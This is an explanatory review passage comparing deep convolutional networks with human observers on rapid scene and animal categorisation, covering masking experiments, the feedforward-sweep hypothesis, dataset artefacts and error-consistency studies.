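# Comparing deep convolutional networks with people on rapid scene categorisation

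## Rapid scene categorisation and the networks compared with it

Rapid scene categorisation is deciding what kind of scene a photograph shows, or whether it contains a given kind of thing, after a very brief view. Psychologists have studied this ability since the 1970s. Most people can tell whether an unfamiliar photograph contains an animal after seeing it for a few hundredths of a second, though they make far more mistakes on some pictures than on others. In the last decade or so, researchers have given the same photographs to deep convolutional networks, computer programs that pass an image through many successive layers of learned filters, and compared the networks' answers with people's. The researchers hope to learn whether these networks work anything like the early stages of human vision.

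### One trial

*How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?* (Eberhardt, Cader and Serre, 2016) describes a typical experiment, run over the internet. The participant looks at a cross on a white screen. After 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, a greyscale photograph replaces the cross for 50 milliseconds (ms). The participant then has 500 ms to press S or L, one key for "animal" and the other for "no animal". Anyone who takes longer sees a message, and the researchers leave that trial out of the accuracy figures. A session of 300 pictures takes 20 to 30 minutes.

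In this yes-or-no task, participants see one picture per trial for 50 ms and have a 500 ms response deadline. Both limits keep them from studying the picture, because the exposure ends before the eyes can move to a second spot and the deadline discourages second thoughts. The instructions also encourage quick answers. Those reprinted in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), for a similar task with longer exposures, ask people to look for an animal such as a dog, cat or fish, as opposed to an airplane, truck or boat, and to press the key as fast as they can.

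Many experiments add a mask, a pattern that appears after the picture and cuts short its processing. Without a mask, the visual system can keep processing the picture after it disappears. The stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA) is the time from the start of the picture to the start of the mask. When the mask immediately follows the picture, the SOA equals the exposure time.

If a picture contains an animal, the response "animal" is a hit and "no animal" is a miss. If it contains none, "animal" is a false alarm and "no animal" is a correct rejection. Researchers need both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because a participant can easily change either one by pressing "animal" more or less often. A participant who presses "animal" every time scores a hit on every animal picture and a false alarm on every other picture.

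### The animal experiment of 1996

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) started this line of work with a go/no-go task. They showed people photographs of natural scenes for 20 ms each, with no mask afterwards, and asked them to respond only when the picture contained an animal. The participants had never seen the pictures before and could not know what animal to expect. They were right on 94% of trials, with a median reaction time of 445 ms. Delorme, Richard and Fabre-Thorpe (2000), in *Ultra-Rapid Categorisation of natural scenes does not rely on colour cues*, used a version with 32 ms exposures. Participants rested a hand on a key, and let go and touched the screen when they saw a target. Otherwise they kept still for a full second.

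Thorpe and his co-authors also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Because such recordings are noisy, researchers average them over many trials, aligned to the moment the picture appears. Over the front of the head, the averages for animal pictures and for the others were similar at first and diverged about 150 ms after the picture appeared. The brain had begun to treat the two kinds of picture differently by then, long before participants moved a finger to respond.

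The 150 ms figure might reflect only physical differences between photographs of animals and other photographs, for instance in colour and texture. VanRullen (2008), in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, reports an experiment with Thorpe that controlled for this. Sixteen people alternated between blocks of trials in which they responded to animals and ignored vehicles, and blocks in which they did the reverse. The researchers could then compare the signals for animal photographs as targets and as pictures to ignore, which removed the effect of physical differences. The signals still diverged at around 150 ms, so by then they reflected what the person was looking for as well as what was on the screen.

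Monkeys are even faster than people at this kind of task. Delorme and colleagues cite rhesus macaques that were close to 90% correct, with a median reaction time of 290 ms. People also respond faster with their eyes than with their hands. In *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category*, Crouzet, Joubert and colleagues (2012) showed people two photographs side by side and told them to look at the one with the animal. The earliest reliable eye movements towards it began 120 ms after the pictures appeared.

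### What people report after a glance

A yes-or-no task gives information only about the category the researcher chose. Fei-Fei, Iyer and colleagues (2007), in *What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?*, instead asked people to type whatever they had seen. Their 22 participants, students at the California Institute of Technology, looked at 90 grey photographs of everyday places, 44 indoors and 46 outdoors. Each picture appeared for one of seven exposure times between 27 and 500 ms, followed by a mask of patterned noise. The researchers were prepared to accept very little detail, and one of the sample answers on the prompt screen was "Possibly outdoor. I really cannot tell much." Five other people then scored all 1,980 descriptions against a list of 105 attributes.

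The researchers used a 107 ms exposure to approximate a single fixation, the pause between two eye movements. At 107 ms, people identified indoor and outdoor scenes, streets, offices and restaurants about as reliably as they did at 500 ms. They named birds, dogs and cats much less reliably at 107 ms than at 500 ms, although they could often tell that an animal was there.

At 40 ms, participants who judged whether a picture was indoor or outdoor also tended to mistake indoor pictures for outdoor ones. The tendency remained at 107 ms, even though the set held nearly equal numbers of both. Fei-Fei and colleagues found little evidence that simple image statistics, such as overall brightness, caused it. A bias like this is useful for comparing people with a machine, because a program could match the human score on indoor and outdoor scenes without showing the same bias.

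### The single-pass hypothesis

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot inferred from their 150 ms figure that there seems to be hardly any time for later stages of visual processing to send signals back and change the processing in earlier ones. Activity travels from the retina to the primary visual cortex, then through further areas to the inferotemporal cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects and categories. VanRullen counts up to ten synaptic stages along this route, and in monkeys the neurons at its end fire about 100 ms after a picture appears. That leaves at most roughly 10 to 20 ms per stage, in which most neurons can fire only once.

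Feedforward processing runs once from input to output. Recurrent processing feeds later results back and takes further steps. The hypothesis is that the fastest categorisations rely on a single feedforward pass, which VanRullen calls a sweep.

Masks offer a way to test whether the earliest responses depend on a single pass. If they do, the activity set off by the mask travels behind the activity from the picture and cannot catch up, so the first responses should be the same as without a mask for a period about as long as the SOA. VanRullen reports this result for animal pictures. With an SOA of about 30 ms, the mask left the first 30 ms of correct responses essentially unaffected.

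Some information from a photograph can still get past a mask, though, so VanRullen and Koch repeated the test with letters. People were asked to respond to a P but not to a B or an R. On some trials a P appeared for 26 ms, and then a B or an R replaced it for another 26 ms. On practically all of these trials, people were aware only of the second letter. Yet for about the first 25 ms after responses began to distinguish the letters, people responded just as they did to a P alone. Their responses did not fully match what they had consciously seen until more than 100 ms later. VanRullen takes this to mean that a single pass can drive a quick response, and that awareness probably needs feedback.

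He and his colleagues also tested whether useful visual processing was possible in a single pass. They simulated a four-layer network in which each neuron could fire at most once and the order of firing carried the information. The network found faces in cluttered photographs and almost never responded to photographs without a face.

This evidence makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't prove it. VanRullen acknowledges that feedback connections are everywhere in the visual cortex, and short loops between neighbouring areas might fit inside 150 ms. The timing argument is also strongest for the fastest responses. The median response in the 1996 experiment came almost 300 ms after the scalp signals parted. Moving the hand accounts for a good part of that delay, but the reaction time alone can't show whether the brain also did further visual processing. Eberhardt and colleagues suggest that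 people given longer to respond may process images more deeply by using recurrent circuits.

Herzog and Clarke (2014), in *Why vision is not both hierarchical and feedforward*, argue against treating vision as a strictly feedforward hierarchy. In such a hierarchy, later stages cannot recover information lost earlier, and the arrangement of a display should not change how early stages process its parts. In their experiments, the arrangement did seem to have this effect, since small changes in the overall configuration greatly altered how well people judged a single element. Judging one element among many differs considerably from spotting an animal in a photograph, so their result is stronger evidence against feedforward models as a general account of vision than as an account of the first quick response.

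The hypothesis appealed to modellers because brief exposures and masks seemed to limit human vision to processing that a feedforward model could imitate, and they could test people and the model on the same pictures. Serre, Oliva and Poggio did this in 2007 with a model that followed the anatomy of the visual cortex, and researchers later did it with convolutional networks.

### What a convolutional network is

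A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point (or three, for a colour picture). A convolutional network starts by sliding filters over that grid. Each filter is a smaller grid of numbers, called weights. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the image value beneath it and adds up the products.

A three-by-three filter with weights of +1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right detects vertical edges that are bright on the left and dark on the right. Over an evenly lit patch, the products of the weights and pixel values cancel and the sum is zero. Over an edge with brightness 1 on the left and 0 on the right, the sum is 3. Because the filter slides over the whole picture, it detects such an edge wherever it lies. The program sets negative sums to zero and stores the results as a feature map, a grid that records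 where the filter responded and how strongly. Each layer has many filters and produces one map for each.

The next operation is usually pooling, which divides each map into small regions and keeps only the largest value in each. This shrinks the map and makes the response less sensitive to the exact position of the edge. Another layer of filters then works on the pooled maps, and the process repeats in later layers. In a standard network for classifying pictures, the last layer has one unit for each category, and the unit with the highest value determines the network's answer.

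To train a network, programmers start with weights that do nothing useful, run labelled photographs through it, and measure how far its output is from the right label. They use a procedure called backpropagation to work out how each weight contributed to the error, then shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. They repeat this over a great many pictures. The usual training set is ImageNet, and the version used for its well-known contest has over a million photographs sorted into a thousand object categories. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, dates the method's breakthrough to 2012, when an eight-layer network known as AlexNet far outdid its rivals in that contest. ImageNet's pictures centre on objects, so some researchers who study how the brain handles places have trained networks on photographs of scenes instead.

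*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes how, with training, filters in the early layers come to respond to edges and bars, and those in higher layers to textures and then to more complex objects. This progression resembles the one in the visual cortex, partly by design. The networks alternate filtering and pooling, an arrangement based on two types of cell that Hubel and Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells respond to a bar of a certain orientation in one place, and complex cells respond to the same bar in any of several nearby places. In 1980, Fukushima built a working computer model based on both types.

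A standard deep convolutional network is feedforward, meaning that each picture passes through once and no layer sends signals back. Lindsay therefore advises using brief exposures and masks when comparing such networks with people or animals, because these prevent much of the recurrent processing that the networks lack. But the networks can be much deeper than the visual system, which Eberhardt and colleagues estimate has on the order of ten processing stages, compared with about 150 layers in some of the winning networks of the time. A very deep network can therefore resemble the fast human response in using a single pass, yet do far more processing in that pass than the brain has time for.

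### Three questions for a comparison

When people and a network answer the same yes-or-no question about the same photographs, researchers can compare their accuracy. They can also test whether the pictures that people find hard are hard for the network, and whether a given person and the network make errors on the same trials.

A participant and a network can have equal accuracy but make different errors. If each gets 90 of 100 pictures right, the participant's ten errors may all be birds half hidden by leaves and the network's ten all statues of horses. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) point out in *Beyond accuracy* that two systems can reach similar accuracy with very different strategies, and that these are hardest to tell apart when both systems are close to perfect, because there are few errors to compare.

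A picture's difficulty is measured across a group of people. If 95 people in 100 spot the animal in one photograph and 60 in another, the second is harder, and researchers can check whether the network also does worse on it or answers with less confidence. This comparison is informative because, as Eberhardt and colleagues note, human errors in rapid categorisation follow a pattern, whereas slips of the finger would be spread evenly over the pictures.

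Group averages, however, hide how individuals respond. If 60 people in 100 categorise a photograph correctly, the average doesn't show which 40 missed it, or whether those 40 also missed the same other photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore compare pairs of observers trial by trial. They trace the idea to the psychophysicist David Green, who wanted theories of perception to predict a person's response to each stimulus. A fair comparison has to allow for chance agreement, since two observers who are nearly always right will agree on most trials whatever their methods.

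Eberhardt and colleagues tested how well successive layers of several networks could distinguish pictures with animals from pictures without them. Accuracy rose steadily with depth, and the top layers did better than the human participants. But agreement with people about which pictures were hard rose only as far as the intermediate layers, and then fell.

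## Choosing the pictures and the yes-or-no question

The question and the photographs both affect how well people and networks score, so researchers have to choose them carefully. The phrase "scene task" covers questions about whether a scene contains something, such as an animal or a vehicle, and questions about what kind of place it is, such as natural or man-made, or a beach or not. In a photograph of a cow in a field, only a small part of the picture shows that there is an animal, but almost any part can show whether the scene is natural or man-made.

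### People's speed on the two kinds of question

In Crouzet and colleagues' eye-movement experiment, twelve volunteers looked for animals in one block of trials, vehicles in another, and natural or man-made scenes in two more.

| Target | Earliest reliable eye movement | Median | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 120 ms | 181 ms | 80.9% |
| Natural scene | 160 ms | 217 ms | 72.2% |
| Man-made scene | 160 ms | 212 ms | 73.8% |
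| Vehicle | 180 ms | 207 ms | 63.2% |

The first reliable eye movements towards animals came 40 ms before those towards a type of place. Eye movements towards vehicles came later still, so the speed advantage seems specific to animals and not general to objects. In blocks where vehicles were the target, the fastest eye movements tended to go to the animal on the other side.

The backgrounds also affected accuracy. People found the animal on 87.5% of trials when both pictures had expected backgrounds (animals in nature, vehicles among buildings) and on 75.5% when both had unexpected ones. This difference first appeared at 160 ms, which was also when people could first tell natural from man-made scenes.

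The researchers also ran four simple computer models of vision on the same photographs. Three did better than chance, and all three classified places better than objects, whereas people did best with animals. The experiment is a limited guide to yes-or-no tasks because its participants chose between two pictures. The scenes without animals or vehicles were also a separate set of photographs, so the pictures may explain some of the difference in results between the questions.

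In *The natural/man-made distinction is made before basic-level distinctions*, Loschky and Larson (2009) showed 80 students grey photographs for 12 ms each. A mask appeared 12 to 72 ms after the start of the photograph (the SOA), though some trials had no mask. A word then appeared, and the students pressed a key to answer yes or no to whether it matched the picture. One group saw only the words "natural" and "man-made", and the other saw eight narrower labels such as "coast" and "street". On a sensitivity scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, students scored 0.88 with the broad labels and 0.83 with the narrow ones. The gap shrank as the SOA grew.

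At short SOAs, the students with narrow labels also tended to answer "no". Loschky and Larson suspected that the design caused this, because a coast had to be told apart from seven other kinds of place, while "natural" and "man-made" covered four each. In a second experiment, with 56 students, they used two categories at a time, and the bias disappeared. Students distinguished pairs such as coast and city centre (0.85) about as well as natural and man-made scenes (0.87). They scored only 0.72 when both categories were natural or both were man-made, as with coast and open country, and at the shortest SOA they did barely better than guessing on these pairs.

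Loschky and Larson conclude that people make the natural/man-made distinction before finer ones. They acknowledge that the finer distinctions may simply be harder, since a coast looks more like open country than like a city centre, and that recordings of brain activity may be needed to settle the matter.

### Measuring how hard each picture is

Sofer, Crouzet and Serre (2015), in *Explaining the Timing of Natural Scene Understanding with a Computational Model*, tested whether the difficulty of the pictures explains such differences. They scored each picture by how easily a simple program could place it in the right category, then checked whether people's responses varied with that score.

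They first turned each photograph into a list of 512 numbers with a method called gist. It runs 32 filters over the grey picture, one for each combination of four sizes and eight orientations. It then divides the picture into a four-by-four grid and averages each filter's response in each cell. The list records roughly where the picture has fine or coarse detail and which way the edges run, without identifying any object.

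A separate classifier, trained for each question, multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight and adds the results. The sign of the total decides the answer. A picture with a total near zero lies close to the boundary between the categories, where a small change would flip the answer. The same photograph can lie far from the boundary for "natural or man-made" and close to it for "beach or not".

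Sofer and colleagues usually trained the classifier on 80% of the pictures and tested it on the rest, repeating this with many random splits to get a stable value for each picture. A picture's discriminability is, in effect, how often the classifier labelled it correctly when it was in the test set. This measure agreed closely with the picture's average distance from the classifier's boundary.

They first tried the measure on published results. Greene and Oliva had measured how long people needed to see a picture to reach a fixed accuracy on 14 scene questions, and people needed less time on questions with higher discriminability (a rank correlation of −0.57). For 105 pairs of scene categories from another laboratory, discriminability had a correlation of 0.64 with people's sensitivity. The measure is a crude description of a picture, and these moderate correlations leave much of the variation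 unexplained.

In the paper's first experiment, eight people sorted 960 photographs, spanning five levels of discriminability, as natural or man-made. Each picture appeared for 7 ms, with a 500 ms response deadline. People were right on 83% of trials, and all eight were faster and more accurate on pictures with higher discriminability. The effect on speed was small, at about 4 ms per level, or about 16 ms between the easiest and hardest pictures.

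The second experiment concerned the usual advantage of broad categories such as "natural" over narrow ones such as "forest". Many psychologists had taken it as evidence that the brain sorts pictures into broad categories first. Sofer and colleagues used the classifier to search combinations of scene types for one set of pictures that should produce the advantage and another that should reverse it. Twenty-four people took part, and half saw each set. The broad question was whether a picture was man-made or natural, and the narrow one was whether it showed a forest or some other natural scene.

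In the set meant to favour the broad question, the natural scenes were beaches, cultivated fields and coral reefs, and the man-made ones were alleys, streets and skyscrapers. People's sensitivity (d′, a measure of how well they tell two classes apart, regardless of any bias towards one answer) was 2.31 on the broad question and 1.44 on the narrow one. In the other set, the natural scenes were beaches, icebergs and deserts, and the man-made ones were alleys, amphitheatres and highways. With these pictures, sensitivity was 1.85 on the broad question and 2.28 on the narrow one. People also answered the broad question 8 ms faster than the narrow one with the first set, but 19 ms slower with the second.

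The experiment was small, and participants could browse the pictures beforehand. The researchers also dropped a third question, about mountains, because people traded speed against accuracy differently on it. Still, the reversal shows that the advantage depends on the pictures, and it can also depend on the order of the questions. In *The Time-Course of Ultrarapid Categorization*, Vanmarcke, Calders and Wagemans (2016) found that 136 students needed less time to detect furniture or vehicles than beds, chairs, planes or cars, but they cite earlier work in which the advantage vanished when the target category changed every few trials.

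Gist is a weaker guide to animals. It was one of three models that did better with places than with objects in Crouzet and colleagues' experiment, and Sofer and colleagues expected objects to need richer features. Even so, the reversal reported by Sofer and colleagues matters for any comparison with a network. Researchers can raise or lower human accuracy on the same question by changing the pictures, so a claim that a network beats people at recognising forests holds only for the pictures tested.

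### Clues left by the photographer

Many experiments on animal detection used the Corel Stock Photo Library, a commercial collection by professional photographers. Zhu, Drewes and Gegenfurtner (2013) report in *Animal Detection in Natural Images* that its animals are in sharp focus at the centre of the picture against a mostly blurred background, while the pictures without animals are mostly landscapes in focus throughout. A program can therefore detect animals fairly well by checking where the picture is sharp.

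Drewes, Huebner and colleagues, in *How Natural are Natural Scenes?*, found this clue while training a classifier on 11,000 pictures. The classifier used only the amount of detail at each scale, orientation and place, and it separated animal from non-animal pictures with 78% accuracy. They then compared the Corel pictures with a new collection, the Tübingen Natural Image Database. The classifier's accuracy fell to 73%, and people's fell from 89% to 81%. They conclude that the blur greatly affects algorithms and barely affects people. That conclusion rests on a further classifier, which they call independent of the artefact and whose accuracy fell from 74% to 62%. In the main comparison, people's accuracy fell more than the classifier's.

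*Animal detection in natural scenes* (Wichmann, Drewes and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence on what people use to detect animals. Torralba and Oliva had suggested that a picture's power spectrum, the amount of contrast at each scale and orientation, could reveal whether it contained an animal. Wichmann and his co-authors found that people's performance hardly depended on the spectrum. They proposed that photographers separate the animal from its background when they take the picture, which changes the spectrum and may also make the animal easier to see. Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Classification of Natural Scenes*, had already equalised the spectra of 400 pictures, which reduced their algorithm's accuracy to chance but people's accuracy only slightly.

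Colour can give a program a similar advantage. In York University's *Shape is key to rapid sighting of animals* (2009), the psychologist James Elder says that an algorithm could use colour to separate animal from non-animal pictures fairly reliably, but people could not. Many of the experiments described here use grey pictures, which remove this advantage.

### Distractors from somewhere else

The pictures without a target, or distractors, need as much care. Drewes, Trommershäuser and Gegenfurtner (2011), in *Parallel visual search and rapid animal detection in natural scenes*, point out that most earlier two-picture experiments paired photographs at random, so a zebra in Africa might appear beside the New York skyline. An observer could choose correctly from the grassland alone. Drewes and colleagues photographed single animals in wide, empty surroundings and cropped the pictures so that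 the animal could appear in any of eight positions, and people still found the animals quickly.

Zhu and colleagues used similar photographs, matched by cutting the animal and non-animal pictures from the same scenes. In a yes-or-no task with colour pictures, people recognised 93.9% of the Corel animals and 89.6% of the matched ones. With two pictures side by side, people did better on the matched set (89% against 80%), so which set is easier can depend on the task.

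Scalp recordings differed reliably between animal and non-animal pictures for the Corel photographs, but Zhu and colleagues found no similar effect for the matched ones. Part of the early signal in older experiments may therefore come from how photographers took the pictures. With 16 to 18 people per task, though, the experiment could have missed a small difference. VanRullen and Thorpe's experiment avoids this problem because it compared the same pictures as targets and as pictures to ignore.

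Hagen and Laeng (2016) found a related problem in a different task, in which people look for a change between two versions of a scene. In *The Change Detection Advantage for Animals*, they report that the usual advantage for animals disappeared when they placed identical target objects in two sets of scenes.

### Pictures the network has already seen

A network can also score well because its training included the test pictures or close copies of them. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) found 831 ImageNet training pictures that exactly duplicate pictures in the validation set, which researchers hold back for testing, but have different labels. Many more training pictures are crops or resized versions of validation pictures, or come from the same photo shoot. A copy labelled with the wrong dog breed would mislead a network that has to name breeds, but it would probably help one that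 has to answer "animal or no animal", because the label still refers to an animal.

Overlap between training and test pictures is common in other sets too. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-copies in the training set for 3.3% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, two popular collections of tiny labelled pictures. Another group had counted 8% for CIFAR-10, so the figure depends on what counts as a copy.

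Eberhardt and colleagues took their test pictures from ImageNet and used networks already trained on it. They then trained the readout, the simple classifier that gives the yes or no, on 80,000 more ImageNet pictures. Their paper describes no check for copies of the test pictures among the training pictures. Any copies would raise the networks' accuracy and could make them answer confidently on pictures that people find hard.

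### Wrong labels and unequal experience

When a picture is mislabelled, an observer's correct answer counts as an error. Eberhardt and colleagues inspected all their pictures and removed about 17% because they were mislabelled or showed people. Without that step, the readout might have learned some of the same labelling mistakes and been scored as correct for repeating them.

People and networks can also differ in their experience with the categories. Sofer and colleagues note that bird experts, unlike novices, are fastest at naming the particular kind of bird. ImageNet has separate labels for breeds such as the Australian terrier, so a network trained on it has had practice that most participants lack. A broad question such as "animal?" reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the experiment by Eberhardt and colleagues, the network did better than people on snakes, worms and camouflaged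 animals, but worse on typical views, such as a cat facing the camera.

### A checklist for a picture set

- Do the two answers cover equally varied pictures? Eberhardt and colleagues made half their animals mammals and half other animals, and split the rest between artificial objects and natural scenes.
- Can a crude program find the target? Crouzet and colleagues ran a model that only marks the parts of a picture that stand out, and it did no better than chance.
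- Do targets and distractors share the same kinds of background? Crouzet and colleagues put half of their animals and half of their vehicles in natural scenes and the rest in man-made ones. Zhu and colleagues cut both kinds of picture from the same scene.
- Are there copies of the test pictures in the training set? *FineVision* (2025) describes an automatic check that turns each picture into a list of numbers and flags pairs with a similarity of at least 0.95. A flag is only a warning, so a person should look at the pair, as the CIFAR researchers did.
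- Has a person checked the labels? Sofer and colleagues replaced ambiguous pictures, such as a house on a prairie, with others of the same discriminability.
- Do the pictures range from easy to hard? Sofer and colleagues used equal numbers from each of their five levels.
- Did people learn the categories on other pictures? Loschky and Larson first showed their students 80 labelled examples that did not appear in the test.

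## Limiting how long people see the picture

Researchers use a short exposure, a mask or a response deadline to limit people's time and bring human vision closer to a feedforward network's single pass. Each limits something different, and many experiments use only one or two.

### What each limit restricts

A short exposure limits only what the eyes take in, because neurons in the visual system keep responding after the picture has gone. A blank screen does little to disturb these responses, but a mask interferes with them because the visual system has to process it too. The time from the onset of the picture to the onset of the mask (the SOA) therefore sets, very roughly, how long each stage of the visual system can process the picture before the mask interferes.

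The response deadline is a less precise control, because someone who answers within 500 ms may have spent most of that time seeing, deciding or moving a finger. Eberhardt and colleagues also tested deadlines longer than 500 ms.

### Varying the delay before the mask

Bacon-Macé, Macé and colleagues (2005), in *The time course of visual processing*, isolated the effect of the mask by keeping the exposure fixed. Sixteen people saw grey photographs for 6.25 ms each, a single frame on a fast screen, and released a button if the picture contained an animal. The mask began at one of eight SOAs, from 6.25 to 106.25 ms after the start of the picture. It was a rapid series of eight high-contrast noise patterns, some coarse and some fine, lasting about 100 ms.

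With the shortest SOA, people were right on 51.9% of trials, which is no better than guessing. At 12 ms they were above chance, and at 44 ms they reached 85.6%. Accuracy peaked at 91.4% with the longest SOA, but the differences between 44, 81 and 106 ms were not statistically reliable. In the earlier experiment by Delorme and colleagues, people who saw grey pictures for 20 ms with no mask averaged 93%.

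The exposure was 6.25 ms throughout, yet accuracy rose from chance to almost the unmasked level. So a 6 ms flash is enough for people to find an animal, provided the brain has another 40 ms or so to process it undisturbed. Showing a picture for 20 ms without a mask therefore restricts processing very little.

The mask also shifted people's errors towards misses. The hit rate fell sharply at short SOAs, while the false alarm rate stayed about the same at every SOA. With the 6 ms SOA, people released the button on 22.3% of trials, about as often as when the researchers showed only the mask (19.6%). The students in Loschky and Larson's first experiment also leaned towards "no" at short SOAs. Raw accuracy mixes this leaning with the loss of information, so a measure such as d′ is especially important in studies with heavy masks.

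Scalp recordings from the same people showed a gradual effect. The signals for animal and non-animal pictures began to differ at about 150 ms at every SOA, but the difference was smaller when the mask came sooner, and its size closely followed accuracy. Bacon-Macé and colleagues take this as evidence that each stage passes information on continuously, without waiting to finish. They acknowledge that averaging over many trials could hide a more abrupt change on single trials.

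The pattern of the mask matters as well. In a control experiment with ten people, a single fine-grained pattern reduced them to guessing at the shortest SOAs. After a single coarser pattern, they could still get more than 70% right. With two patterns in succession, they were at chance at 6 and 12 ms whichever pattern came first. Two experiments with the same SOA but different masks may therefore limit people's performance to different degrees.

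### What a mask interrupts

Researchers who compare people with feedforward networks usually want the mask to block feedback without disrupting the first feedforward pass. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* describes a typical design, in which 26 people saw each picture for 25 ms, then a blank screen for 25 ms, then a noise mask for 100 ms, and sorted the picture into one of five categories. The SOA was 50 ms, and the mask was intended to minimise signals returning from higher visual areas. Serre, Oliva and Poggio varied the delay before the mask when they tested their feedforward model in 2007.

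It is uncertain whether masks interrupt only feedback. Bacon-Macé and colleagues consider that a mask may interrupt feedback, and they report that people often released the button without explicit understanding of the photograph, which fits the idea that awareness needs feedback. But they also give two ways a mask could disrupt the first pass. Neurons respond sooner to high contrast, so activity from a high-contrast mask could catch up with activity from the lower-contrast parts of a photograph. The mask could also interfere with the slower of the two main pathways from the eye, which carries colour and fine detail and reaches the cortex about 20 ms after the faster one.

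The response times suggest that whether the mask disrupts the first pass of processing depends on the SOA. With an SOA of 31 ms, the fastest correct responses were as common as with 106 ms, and the mask reduced only the later ones. This agrees with VanRullen's result for an SOA of about 30 ms. With 25 ms or less, the mask disrupted even the fastest responses. Performance at very short SOAs therefore probably reflects a disrupted first pass, so it is a poor comparison for a network that completes its pass.

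Longer SOAs can leave time for feedback. VanRullen allows 10 to 20 ms for each processing stage, so a signal could reach the next stage and return in 20 to 40 ms. An SOA of 40 ms would leave time for one or two such loops before the mask interfered. These figures are rough, but they suggest there may be no SOA that spares the whole first pass and rules out all feedback.

### Exposures from 8 to 266 milliseconds

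If feedback makes people's errors differ from those of networks, a short enough viewing time should make the errors more similar. Thomas Klein, Wieland Brendel and Felix Wichmann designed an experiment to test this, which Klein (2024) described in a talk. People sorted masked pictures into eight categories after exposures of 8.3 to 266 ms. Some pictures were ordinary photographs, and others were blurred or had added noise.

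With eight categories, guessing gives 12.5% correct. People scored far above that after seeing the picture for only 16.6 ms, or two frames on the screen. Error consistency between people was also stable by then. This measures how much more often people are right or wrong on the same trials than their accuracies alone would produce. People therefore share a characteristic pattern of errors very early.

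In a conference abstract, *Error consistency between humans and machines as a function of presentation duration*, Klein and Brendel (2024) reported that exposure time strongly affects error consistency. The full paper, *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026, *Journal of Vision*), sets out their hypothesis in more detail. People and networks might extract similar information in the first sweep, and then processes inside each person, such as memory that relies on feedback, might push their answers apart. According to the paper's title, the differences arise early, which counts against this explanation and means that researchers can't expect to remove them just by shortening the exposure.

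### Objects in unusual poses

Extra time affects accuracy much more when the pictures are difficult. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used 3D computer models of 51 kinds of object, including a violin, a stretcher and a jellyfish. They pictured each object upright and rotated into odd positions, without a background.

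Twelve people saw the pictures for 40 ms and twelve others for 150 ms. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed each picture, and then people chose between two names for the object, with no deadline. Everyone later did the task again with the picture on the screen until they answered, which took 2 seconds on average. Five networks chose between the same pairs of names. Two were convolutional and three were transformers, which compare patches of a picture with one another instead of sliding filters over it.

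| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With unlimited time, people were as good at unusual poses as at upright ones, while the networks lost more than 30 points. People's lead over the networks on unusual poses fell from 32 points with unlimited time to 21 at 150 ms and less than 3 at 40 ms.

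The choice of pictures favoured people to some extent. Ollikka and colleagues selected the rotated views using another network, EfficientNet, which had misidentified nearly half of them. The wrong name on offer was also usually one that EfficientNet had rated as likely. The researchers therefore looked separately at the rotated views that EfficientNet had recognised. On those, people with unlimited time were nearly 100% correct and the best of the five networks reached 82%, so the gap was smaller but still clear.

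Unlike in the other conditions, people given unlimited time had seen the same pictures before, and the two names were on the screen from the start. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier glimpse to have had a negligible effect because the task was so easy. Neither difference affects the comparison between 40 and 150 ms, where the improvement was almost 19 points.

At 40 ms people and networks were about equally accurate on unusual poses, but they made different errors. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's. For example, the networks mistook the stretcher for a matchstick, while most people recognised it from its overall shape. People struggled with a jellyfish, whose outline is much like a lampshade's, but the networks recognised it, perhaps from its surface pattern. Each entry in the human data was one person's single response to a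 picture, so slips and lucky guesses probably lowered the agreement with the networks. Even so, the result supports the same conclusion as the Tübingen experiment.

The lack of a deadline may have helped people too. Someone who didn't recognise the picture could read the words "stretcher" and "matchstick" and then reconsider the remembered image. Networks that only classify pictures can't do this. Vision-language models take in text as well as pictures, so they receive both names along with the picture. Some of them did much better on the unusual poses, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, scored 97.7%. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that using the names to reconsider the picture may be one reason, although the models might also have had different training data.

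### When the time limit decides who wins

Exposure time also affects comparisons with newer models. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people and 20 vision-language models on 960 questions about pictures. People saw each picture either for 80 ms or for as long as they wanted, and read the question either before or after seeing it. A mask followed every picture.

People's accuracy rose from 66.9% when they glimpsed the picture before seeing the question to 81.0% when they saw the question first and had no time limit. Thirteen of the 20 models scored higher than people who saw the question after the glimpse, and six scored higher than people in the easiest condition. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the number that outscored people depended on the conditions the researchers chose for the people.

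Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people could look freely, but only 1.8 points at 80 ms. People in a yes-or-no scene task always know the question, so the small gain at 80 ms is the relevant one. However, these questions were about details such as the relation between two objects, and knowing the target might help more when it is simply an animal.

Models that encode the picture separately from the question made errors that overlapped most with those of people who had a glimpse, though only about as much as accuracy alone would predict. Models that read the picture and the question together made errors more like those of people who viewed the picture at their own pace, and on average this resemblance was greater than accuracy alone would predict. Kang and colleagues draw no conclusion about shared mechanisms from these results.

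### Why extra time helps

Ollikka and colleagues discuss several explanations for why longer viewing helps. The simplest is that evidence accumulates. Coarse information reaches the cortex before fine detail, and the signals are noisy, so a longer view lets more detail arrive and averages out more of the noise.

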